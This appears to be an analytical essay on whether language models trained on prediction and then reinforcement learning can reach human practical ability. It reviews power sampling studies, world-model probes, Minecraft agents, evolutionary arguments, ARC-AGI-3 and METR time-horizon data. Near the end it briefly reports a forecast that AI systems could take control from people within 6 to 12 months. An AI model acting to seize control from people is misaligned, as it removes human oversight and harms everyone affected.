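Power sampling recovered 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning in mathematics and did slightly better in programming. But low temperature alone recovered 67% of the gain in mathematics, so the result depends partly on how one samples from the base model in the comparison.

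Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used a lower temperature for the base models too. On the same kind of mathematics problems, power sampling, which raises the probability of a model's most likely answers, added 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points for three base models, while reinforcement learning added about 13. On harder AIME problems, power sampling gave no consistent gain. Base models therefore have more ability than ordinary sampling shows, but power sampling doesn't account for most of what reinforcement learning adds.

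Zhang and colleagues then looked for the tokens that made the difference. They ran a base model with 4 billion weights alongside its trained version. Wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed, they used the trained model's choice, and otherwise they sampled from the base model. They compared this hybrid with simpler interventions on 120 AIME problems:

| Condition | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
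|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Base model, made to write "Wait" at fixed cues | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Hybrid | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Model after reinforcement learning | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The hybrid took only about 4% of its tokens from the trained model but recovered 90.5% of the gain. A single opening word, which the trained model nearly always used, recovered 35% of the gain. It probably works like the "White wins" prompt in chess, by making the text resemble the work of a careful solver. By contrast, forcing the model to write "Wait" hurt performance, even though the trained model uses the word about 19 times as often as the base model. "Wait" helps only where there is something to check, and recognizing those places seems to be part of what the model learned from results.

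With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of these problems, the trained model 61.4% and the hybrid 67.5%. Zhang and colleagues point out that the hybrid is a new system and that its result doesn't prove reinforcement learning created new lines of reasoning. The result does show that the trained model's own score over many attempts understates how useful its choices were.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by changing the base model's internal activity. They sorted the sentences in trained models' reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. For each kind, they found a direction in which shifting the base model's activity made it write such sentences. They then used the trained model to determine when to apply each shift, while the base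 model wrote the text.

This recovered about 76% of the gap between base and trained models for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for four models trained by distillation, which means imitating the reasoning of a stronger model. Reinforcement learning therefore seems mainly to have taught these models when to use procedures they already had, whereas distillation seems to have taught new ones. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a distilled model solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts the models were given.

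In these experiments, the base models learned their procedures by predicting human-written text, which contained enough examples of people checking their work and trying again for a model to learn to do both. The experiments are evidence that models can copy such habits from text during pretraining, but they can't show whether predicting a record that contained no human reasoning would have produced them.

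### Where training on results goes further

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new composite abilities by improving the small steps that a base model can already do. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half of the time. Its chance of a full solution is about one in a million, and its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts is only 0.024%. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model solves the problem on 12% of single attempts. The base model could already do each step, but anyone who measured only whole solutions would call the ability new. Much of the disagreement over whether reinforcement learning "creates" ability depends on whether one measures steps or whole solutions.

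The harder case is a problem that the starting model never solves. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that a common family of training methods can make no progress if the model can't generate any correct answers. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, got around this by giving partial credit. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build machines that sort robots by their coloured tape, and wrote new puzzles in a programming language they had invented, so the solutions couldn't have been in the pretraining text. Their starting model, which had 4 billion weights and had already been trained to follow instructions, failed every test puzzle in one family, even with 128 attempts at each.

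At first, rewarding only complete solutions taught the model nothing. Rewarding the share of tests that a program passed then improved performance for about 100 steps, but progress stalled with complete solutions still below 0.01%. When the reward went back to complete solutions only, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Partial credit had brought the model to the point where it occasionally succeeded, and ordinary reinforcement learning could work from there. Natural selection also needs intermediate stages to be useful, as when a patch of light-sensitive skin helps animals long before eyes evolve.

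I think this is the clearest evidence that training on results can give a language model an ability it lacked, but it is narrow. The test puzzles came from the same family as the 742 training puzzles. In separate experiments with programs that simulate bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar features, but did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution. The model had also learned programming from human text, though no human had written in this language.

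ProRL, a 2025 project at the chip company Nvidia, had already reported that much longer reinforcement learning could extend the range of problems a model can solve, including letter-grid puzzles that the starting model did poorly on. The starting model had already learned from a stronger model's written solutions, so the comparison doesn't begin with a model trained only to predict ordinary text.

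Cai and colleagues combined imitation with reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained it on about 20 solutions from a stronger model, and then used reinforcement learning. Across five starting models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The models learned new methods by imitating the stronger model, and reinforcement learning then made those methods reliable. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues more generally that the label "reinforcement learning" doesn't determine whether training creates new abilities. That depends on whether the process adds search, interaction or new information, or only changes the probabilities of behaviours the model already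 had.

Most of these tests involve a single written answer, which is a limited test of practical ability. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent that searches a collection of documents over many steps, reads what it finds and decides what to look up next. After three rounds of reinforcement learning on biomedical questions, the agent's best of two attempts scored higher than the starting model's best of 16. Of the questions in another set that the starting model had failed 16 times, 37% became solvable at least some of the time after training.

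Sixteen failures are weak evidence that a model can't answer a question, since a model with a 5% chance per attempt would fail 16 times in a row 44% of the time. The starting model, GLM 4.5 Air, had also already been trained further after pretraining. Still, the best of many attempts improved, which is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues saw in mathematics. They had suggested that interacting with an environment over many steps might make the difference.

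Another KARL experiment helps explain what the agent learned. The agent's searches produce more text than fits in its prompt, so it has to shorten its notes and continue from the shorter version. The researchers used separate models for searching and for shortening the notes. The starting model scored 0.44 on hard search questions when it did both. Using the trained model only for searching raised the score to 0.46, using it only for shortening raised it to 0.54, and using it for both raised it to 0.57. Most of the gain came from learning what to keep. This fits the argument that a system with limited room should represent what affects its decisions, because a reward for answers teaches the model which details matter later and log loss on ordinary text does not.

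### Agents that never learned from text

Reinforcement learning on language models starts from a network that already writes sensible sentences, which avoids Karpathy's cold start problem. If a network with random weights had to pick five particular tokens in a row from a vocabulary of 128,000 to state an answer, it would succeed about once in 3 × 10²⁵ attempts. Yue and colleagues call the pretrained starting point a double-edged sword because it makes exploration possible but keeps the model close to what it already does.

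Karpathy's failed web agent dates from the time of Universe, OpenAI's 2016 platform for training agents on games, web pages and other programs. OpenAI's later work on the game Minecraft comes close to a controlled test of his explanation for the failure. In 2022 its researchers inferred which keys and mouse movements players had used in about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a network to predict the players' next actions. Training this network further with reinforcement learning produced agents that could make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a skilled player over 20 minutes. When the same reinforcement learning started from random weights, the agent earned almost no reward.

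People supplied the behaviour in those videos, so the experiment shows the value of human examples as much as the value of prediction. DeepMind's XLand agents (2021) learned without such examples, in a simulated three-dimensional world with more variety than AlphaZero's board games. The final generation had played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. The agents could do something sensible in new games such as hide-and-seek, but these games used the same simulator and the same few kinds of object.

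Dreamer, a system described in *Nature* in 2025, complicates Karpathy's account because it collected diamonds in Minecraft without learning from human play. It trains a network to predict what will follow from its own actions, then practises inside those predictions. Every agent its developers trained for Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at 20 steps per second. The developers did give Dreamer help that wild animals and players on ordinary servers don't get, by rewarding it for 12 milestones on the way to a diamond and making blocks quicker to break.

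So human data isn't strictly necessary, even for a task that takes thousands of actions, and prediction can help without any text. Dreamer predicts the results of its own actions, which is closer to what an animal learns than predicting a writer's next word is. But its skill doesn't extend beyond Minecraft. No agent trained without human data can do nearly as wide a range of tasks as a language model, most likely because no simulator contains as many different situations as people have written about. In XLand and Minecraft, people still chose the worlds and the rewards, though they did not supply the solutions.

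### What prediction leaves inside a network

Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs, lets researchers study prediction with almost no human behaviour in the data. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on 20 million games in which a program picked legal moves at random. The network's only input was lists of moves, and it learned to predict a legal next move with an error rate of 0.01%.

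The researchers then trained a second, small network to work out the contents of each square from the first network's internal activity. It was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% when the first network had random weights. When they edited the activity to change the board it represented, the predicted moves changed to match. Training on prediction had therefore produced a representation of the board that the network used. Because the moves in the training data were random, this representation can't have come from copying skilled players.

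Good prediction doesn't guarantee a consistent model, though. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in New York. It nearly always suggested a legal turn and could find routes between two points. But when they reconstructed the street map that its predictions implied, the map contained streets that don't exist, including some that would have had to pass over others. When they closed 1% of the streets and forced detours, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. The network had learned enough to continue ordinary trips, which rarely exposed its mistakes.

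The same group's *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests for a world model in a different way. It fits a trained network to many small artificial datasets and checks which patterns the network tends to extrapolate. A network that predicted orbits using Newton's laws should easily learn other quantities that follow from those laws. Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on orbits could predict the next positions well but fail to apply Newton's mechanics to a related task such as estimating forces. Their networks trained on Othello tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves.

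We would expect a predictor with limited capacity to make that last error, since two boards with the same legal moves require the same prediction for the next move. The boards can lead to different moves later, so a perfect predictor would have to distinguish them, but doing so may reduce log loss only slightly. Natural selection doesn't require consistent maps either. In 1978, Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe found that people tend to place Reno east of San Diego, because Nevada is mostly east of California. Reno is actually west of San Diego. People still drive to Reno without trouble, because they can read road signs and correct themselves.

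Whether a faulty map matters depends on how a system uses it. The theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that an agent able to reach a wide range of destinations despite closures would need an accurate map. The taxi network was trained only to continue other drivers' trips, so it had the same weakness as a machine that learns to steer from recordings.

### Uneven ability

If a model's abilities come from its training text, it should do better on tasks that resemble that text. Tom McCoy and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a simple code that shifts every letter along the alphabet by a fixed number of places. GPT-4 decoded messages correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely sentence. The decoding rule is the same in both cases, so a person who knew it should not do much worse on the unlikely sentences.

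The same researchers later tested o1, an OpenAI model that had gone through much more reinforcement learning. It did better overall but was still more accurate when the answer was a likely sentence. Reinforcement learning had reduced this bias from text prediction but had not removed it.

Sun and colleagues measured how uneven models' performance was on tasks of gradually increasing difficulty. In 2025, GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship model, wrote correct programs for about 80% of the easiest problems with several bouncing balls but only about 10% of those at medium difficulty. With several containers, it managed only about 30% even on the easiest problems. Later models may well do better on these tests. The results show how quickly performance could fall when a problem combined familiar parts, even though models could already solve difficult competition problems.

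Reinforcement learning also makes abilities uneven. The version of *KARL* trained only on biomedical questions improved from 66.0 to 85.0 on those questions, but fell from 44.7 to 42.2 on long web-style searches and from 72.7 to 68.3 on financial documents. It improved on three other kinds of search, so some of what it learned carried over. Karan and Du report a larger drop in Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, whose programming score fell from 21.3% to 13.4% after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Power sampling from the original model reached 73.2% in programming, so the ability was present before the training on mathematics, which made it harder to reach.

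Models' strengths therefore depend on what text people wrote and which tasks developers could score. Neither the text nor the tasks include much of what a mechanic learns by touch, and a task whose result takes a year to appear is hard to use for reinforcement learning. This explanation predicts broad tendencies better than individual failures. Mistakes in counting letters, for example, come partly from how models receive text.

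Human ability is also uneven, and this too may reflect the conditions that shaped it. In one logic puzzle, people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule such as "if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other". Richard Griggs and James Cox reported in 1982 that none of their 40 students solved the abstract version, but about three quarters solved a version with the same logical form, in which they checked whether people in a bar were old enough to drink beer. The psychologist Leda Cosmides argued that natural selection gave people a special ability to spot those who break social rules, although others think familiarity with such rules explains the result. As with the rest of the evidence, comparing these students with a language model is difficult because the model learned from text by people who find the bar version easy.

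## Arguments about reaching human practical ability

Whether systems trained first on prediction can reach human practical ability is partly an engineering question, but the best-known arguments on both sides begin with evolution.

### Evolution as an existence proof

Birds and bats showed that flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. In the 1970s the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that human intelligence shows the same thing about intelligent machines. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out this kind of argument in steps:

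1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing intelligence isn't very hard for an evolutionary process.
3. If it isn't very hard for an evolutionary process, it isn't extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it isn't extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

This argument doesn't require engineers to copy evolution. In another version, they would rerun evolution on computers, but that would take far more computation than is available.

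One objection to the second step is that everyone who asks how likely intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did, whether it evolves on most planets with life or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Its evolution here is therefore equally likely under both theories, so by Bayes's rule it can't favour one over the other.

Philosophers disagree about whether this objection works. Some accept the self-indication assumption, which says that your own existence is evidence for theories on which more observers like you exist. That would favour theories on which intelligence is common by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, more than any biological evidence could outweigh. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some will object to settling a scientific question this way. The main alternative is to reason as if you were picked at random from all observers. You then learn nothing from the fact that evolution produced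 intelligence on your planet, and have to look for evidence that not every observer would find.

Other clever animals provide some evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses, crows and elephants separately evolved good memories and the use of tools. Observers have to find intelligence in their own line of descent but not in others, so these cases suggest that getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal isn't very hard. They are weaker evidence about the step from a clever animal to a person, because an octopus's brain might work in a way that couldn't be extended to human intelligence, just as a chess program can't be extended to running a shop.

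The timing of human evolution gives some evidence about that last step. Suppose that intelligence requires n steps, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within time t is proportional to tⁿ. The Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years, so people appeared after roughly 80% of the available time. Among planets where intelligence evolves, it would appear this early on a fraction 0.8ⁿ. That is 21% for seven steps but only about 1% for twenty, which makes a long series of very hard steps unlikely. Where intelligence does evolve, the hard steps also tend to be spread out over the whole period, so it is very unlikely that more than one happened in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees.

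Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the objection weakens the existence argument without defeating it. The argument also needs some reason to think that engineers can find in decades what selection took hundreds of millions of years to find, and evolution doesn't provide one. Even if every step holds, the conclusion is about search in general. Natural selection favored animals that left more descendants, and its success gives no particular reason to expect a search scored by log loss on text to find a similar design. Moravec's argument doesn't depend on how the machine learns, so he could make it in 1976, decades before anyone trained a large language model.

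### General ability as a by-product

Natural selection on the African savannah produced brains that later did mathematics and built rockets, although proving theorems did not help anyone there leave more descendants. Selection for a narrow target can therefore produce broad abilities, and training a model to predict the next token might do the same.

One reason to expect this is that a general method can take up less room in a network than a long list of separate answers. In a 2023 paper, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, using 30% of the possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. After much longer training, with a penalty on large weights, it got nearly all the other pairs right. The researchers worked out from its weights that it was adding with trigonometric identities. The training had rewarded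 correct answers only on those 30% of pairs, but the general method gave those answers with smaller weights.

The comparison with evolution gives only limited reason to expect that training on prediction will produce human practical ability. Animals have had nervous systems for more than half a billion years, but only one species builds rockets. Our ancestors also had varied problems to solve, such as tracking prey, making tools and keeping allies, and natural selection favored those who solved them well. A language model's training text covers far more subjects than life on the savannah did, but the loss measures how well the model predicts descriptions. Training on that loss probably produces broad knowledge and general methods for the kinds of problems that people write out. It is less clear that it produces the ability to cope with a situation that nobody has described.

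ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests something close to this. The games come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored under 1%. In September the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on its standard harness, the software that shows the game to a model and carries out the moves it chooses. The foundation uses that harness to compare models on equal terms.

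A system that began with text prediction can therefore learn small, unfamiliar worlds by acting in them. Astra was also trained with reinforcement learning, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each stage contributed to the score. The games also respond immediately to every move, unlike most practical tasks.

### The brain's learning algorithm

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, draws the opposite lesson from the savannah. Eight billion people share basically one brain design, and none of them needs a redesign to take up a new kind of work. A person who tries to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets much better within a few hours. Byrnes attributes this to the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as a single learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units, that begins with random connections and learns nearly everything. The algorithm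 has to be fairly simple because its specification fits in the genome.

He thinks that language models lack this "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that developers make up for it with huge amounts of computation and engineering. He guesses that someone who found the brain's method could use something like one gaming graphics card to train a system with human-level ability, with a thousandth of the computation that language models took in 2022. He said such systems were probably 5 to 25 years away.

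Neuroscientists don't agree that the cortex is as uniform as this, or that it does so much by itself. The newborn zebra in Karpathy's example can run because of circuits it didn't have to learn. Byrnes's fallback argument is that the design of the whole brain must also fit in the genome. But the genome can hold up to 800 megabytes, which leaves room for a good deal of complex machinery.

Another common objection is that if a much better method existed, one of the companies spending billions on AI would have found it. Byrnes replies that a discovery can be simple in hindsight and still take a very long time to make. His examples include the mathematics of cause and effect, which confused researchers for decades before the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others gave it a clear framework.

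The larger gap in the argument is that even if brains learn in one way, language models might reach the same abilities in another, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Byrnes thinks language models will never reach those abilities, but says that he won't argue for this view and that everyone will find out quite soon.

He explained his reasoning further in an early 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates. He said that language models get their power mainly from imitating what people usefully did in similar situations, whereas human brains get theirs from reinforcement learning and planning. He therefore expects language models to struggle more the further a task is from anything people have written down or companies have paid someone to demonstrate.

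He also no longer says that language models will plateau, because the word implies that they will stop improving altogether. He expects them to keep improving, as chess programs still do, while staying weaker than people in certain ways. He admitted that, if forced to guess in advance, he would have underestimated what they can now do. The ARC-AGI-3 scores count against a strong version of his claim about novelty, since the designers built the games to be unfamiliar. A weaker version, in which models do worse as tasks become less familiar, fits most of the evidence but would be hard to refute.

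His test for general intelligence is whether an AI, or a group of AIs, can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help. He compares current systems to people who could do parts of that work only if angels kept assigning tasks and putting the project back on track. The test is a good one for practical ability because a company has to deal for years with customers and competitors who react to what it does. It is less useful as a measurement because very few groups of people would pass, and a capable system might fail only because a bank requires a human signature. Nobody has announced that an AI has passed it.

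### Starting from culture, and learning on the job

A predictor has an advantage over a newborn because it learns from writing, which contains what people have learned over thousands of years, including things that nobody fully understood. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter cassava, which contains cyanide, by grating, washing and soaking it over several days before they bake it. The procedure works even if the cook doesn't know why, because generations of people kept what seemed to do no harm. A model that can predict a description of the procedure has the result without the generations of trial and error. A child also inherits these methods, but has time to learn only a tiny part of them.

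The difficulty is learning after training. Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that a useful agent should be like an employee or an intern, and that people don't hire current agents for such jobs because "they just don't work". One fault he listed is that "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." A new employee usually doesn't repeat a mistake after being told about it once.

The prediction objective doesn't require the weights to stay fixed after training. A company could keep training a model on its own emails and documents with the same log loss. In practice, gradient descent usually needs many examples to learn a fact that a person remembers after one conversation, and training on new material tends to damage what the network has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. So developers mostly leave the weights unchanged and put new information in the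 prompt.

A prompt can hold a lot of text, but not a career's worth. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, so at 20,000 words a day, the rate Grimmer used for human speech, the prompt would be full in about 38 days. After that, the system has to choose what to keep. The document-searching agent in *KARL* gained most of its improvement from learning to do this. Managing the prompt also seems to matter on ARC-AGI-3, where Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with the same weights when the foundation tested it with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the prompt.

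Better note-keeping may therefore replace much of continual learning. Notes seem less likely to replace experience that people can't put into words, such as an experienced editor's sense that a paragraph is wrong. If developers have enough examples, they can train that kind of skill into the next version of a model, and every copy then has it. People can't copy their experience this way, but they can learn from it as they work, while a model's next version can be months away.

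### Skills of the body

Moravec also noticed that computers could play good draughts and do well on intelligence tests long before they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. He argued that selection had worked on perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought was recent, and people find it difficult because they are not yet very good at it. If he is right, language models have begun with the easy part. A text predictor would also lack the data for the hard part, because writing records bodily skill much less well than abstract thought.

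The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that text is too narrow a source of training data. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two million bytes per second. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported his view that such models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He still supports training on prediction, and his own research trains networks to predict abstract features of what will happen in a video instead of individual pixels.

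Children who are blind from birth learn to speak, reason and manage everyday life, so the volume of visual data can't be the most important factor. But they do get years of touch and movement, which text-trained models don't.

Robot experiments can show what pretraining on web data contributes. In 2023, Google DeepMind described RT-2, a network that first learned from images and text on the web and then learned to predict the recorded actions of robots, which the researchers wrote as tokens. Both stages used the same kind of prediction. RT-2 succeeded in 62% of tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and settings, compared with 32% for its predecessor. It could pick out a toy dinosaur when someone asked for the extinct animal. But the researchers reported that the web data had not taught the robot any new movements, only how to apply the recorded ones to more things.

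In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence went further, showing a robot that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in. It too started from a network trained on images and text, which was then trained on recordings of robots. Robots have learned to walk through a different kind of training. Researchers in Zurich reported in 2020 that a four-legged robot could cross mud, snow and rubble after reinforcement learning in a simulator, with no text.

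How long ago an ability evolved is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. Eyes are about as old as legs, yet by 2015 neural networks could sort photographs into categories about as accurately as people, because the internet had millions of labelled photographs. Recordings of hands at work are much scarcer. DROID, one of the larger public collections, took 13 institutions a year to assemble and contains about 350 hours of robot activity. A four-year-old has had about 45 times as much practice using a body. This suggests that the main obstacle to dexterous robots is a shortage of data. Companies can collect more, although doing so costs far more than collecting text.

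Much practical work doesn't need a body. An AI system with a computer can already try to manage a project, repair software or sell insurance by telephone.

### Long tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures this kind of work by how long it would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half of the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR assigned lengths to 228 software tasks. Usually about four programmers attempted each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks there weren't enough usable attempts, so METR used an expert's estimate instead. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes.

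By May 2026 the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the strongest models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update for METR published in November, added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Astra's horizon is now about one working week and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

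Equal proportional increases in time horizon can reflect unequal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI systems. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially overall.

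Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. All of these models had gone through reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and the abilities that improved fastest, such as coding and mathematics, are those where a program can check the answer and supply a reward. For judgement, a system has to rely more on what it learned from prediction. The internet contains many examples of people judging arguments, so if prediction were enough, one might have expected models to do better at it.

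The companies' own work is a harder test than a benchmark, because nobody has simplified the tasks beforehand. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often coding agents completed research tasks at the company without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, an OpenAI report from September found that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

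The October success rates allow a rough estimate of the agents' reliability on shorter tasks. In METR's usual model, the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time a task doubles in length. The agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of about 2.8 hours (odds of 0.85) and 35% of tasks of about 5.7 hours (odds of 0.54), so each doubling multiplies the odds by 0.63. On this model, the agents should succeed half of the time on tasks of about 2.2 hours and 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes.

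Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, and about 9 minutes for Google. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because he raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times longer than his figure for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. Part of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks, since an expert in a field can be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers who set the times. Naam adds that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can score. The benchmark estimates were also extrapolated from a general index of ability, which could account for some of the rest.

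The same results are somewhat encouraging because errors ruin fewer long tasks than a simple calculation would suggest. If a 5.7-hour task were a chain of 21 independent 16-minute pieces, and failing any piece ruined the task, agents with an 80% success rate per piece would finish only about 1% of such tasks. They finish 35%. Either they recover from many of their mistakes, unlike the steering programs that copied a good driver, or their failures are concentrated in tasks that are difficult throughout.

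Paid work outside the AI companies has so far been harder to automate than these figures might suggest. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, contains 240 freelance projects that had taken people an average of about 29 hours each. The best agent produced work that a client would accept on 2.5% of them, and many failures were basic, such as incomplete or corrupted files. That result is a year old, and newer models would very likely do better. Models have improved quickly at simple computer use. On OSWorld, a 2024 test of operating ordinary programs through the screen, people completed 72% of the tasks and the best model at the time completed 12%. OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of the test in March 2026. Most of those tasks take a person only a few minutes, and the models had again gone through every stage of training.

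### What researchers now expect

Some people who expect present methods to be enough think that today's systems, even if they lack some necessary abilities, will speed up AI research until the remaining problems are solved. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at whether this is happening. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and staff said they used the models mainly as assistants. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but wasn't confident of this.

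Outsiders can't check much of the assessment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The measure of progress also consists of tasks that are easy to verify, the kind models do best. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

Many people changed their forecasts anyway. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI systems could take control from people within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a system that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

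In October 2025, before most of these results, Karpathy estimated that agents that can do an employee's job were about a decade away. He based this on 15 years of watching predictions in the field, and he described the remaining problems as difficult but solvable. He and Christiano therefore disagree mostly about speed, while LeCun and Byrnes think the field needs a different kind of system.

Even that disagreement is smaller than it seems, because language models might help invent the different kind of system. Byrnes doubts they will contribute much more than earlier research software did. He adds that he isn't sure it matters to him if they do find the new method by themselves, because he is concerned about the systems that come afterwards. Those systems might reach human practical ability without any pretraining on text.
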